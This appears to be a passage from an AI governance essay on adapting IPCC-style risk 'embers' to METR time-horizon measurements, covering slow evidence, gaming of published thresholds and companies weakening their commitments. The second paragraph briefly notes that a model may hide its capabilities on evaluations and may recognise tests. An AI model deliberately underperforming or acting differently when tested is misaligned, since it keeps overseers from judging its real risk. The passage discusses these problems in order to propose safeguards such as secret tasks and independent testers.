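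**The evidence arrives too late.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. If an ember turns yellow only after investigators have attributed harm, and attribution takes a year, models that started at 2 hours will have reached roughly 7 to 16 hours before anyone can colour the bar yellow at 2. The illustrative step to red begins at 8. An AI version should therefore drop the IPCC's rule and accept strong experimental evidence for yellow, even though that would produce some false alarms.

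**A published threshold can become a target.** *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version of METR's test had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered, so one or two extra successes raised the measured time horizon considerably. It also notes that developers were already training on similar tasks. A developer has reason to inflate its score if it wants prestige, or to keep it low if it faces regulation. A model may also hide what it can do. Secret test tasks and outside testers would help with both inflated and understated scores, though less if the model recognises tests.

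**A company might also treat everything below red as permitted**, or lobby to move the red upwards. Leaving the thresholds unpublished wouldn't prevent this, since a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk whether or not it says which. Stelling and colleagues argue that stating the risk tolerance openly makes any later weakening visible, and they found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. For an ember to make weakening visible, the people who draw it would have to publish each old version beside the new one and explain why any transition moved. They should also be independent of the developers, who could otherwise choose where their own models turn red.
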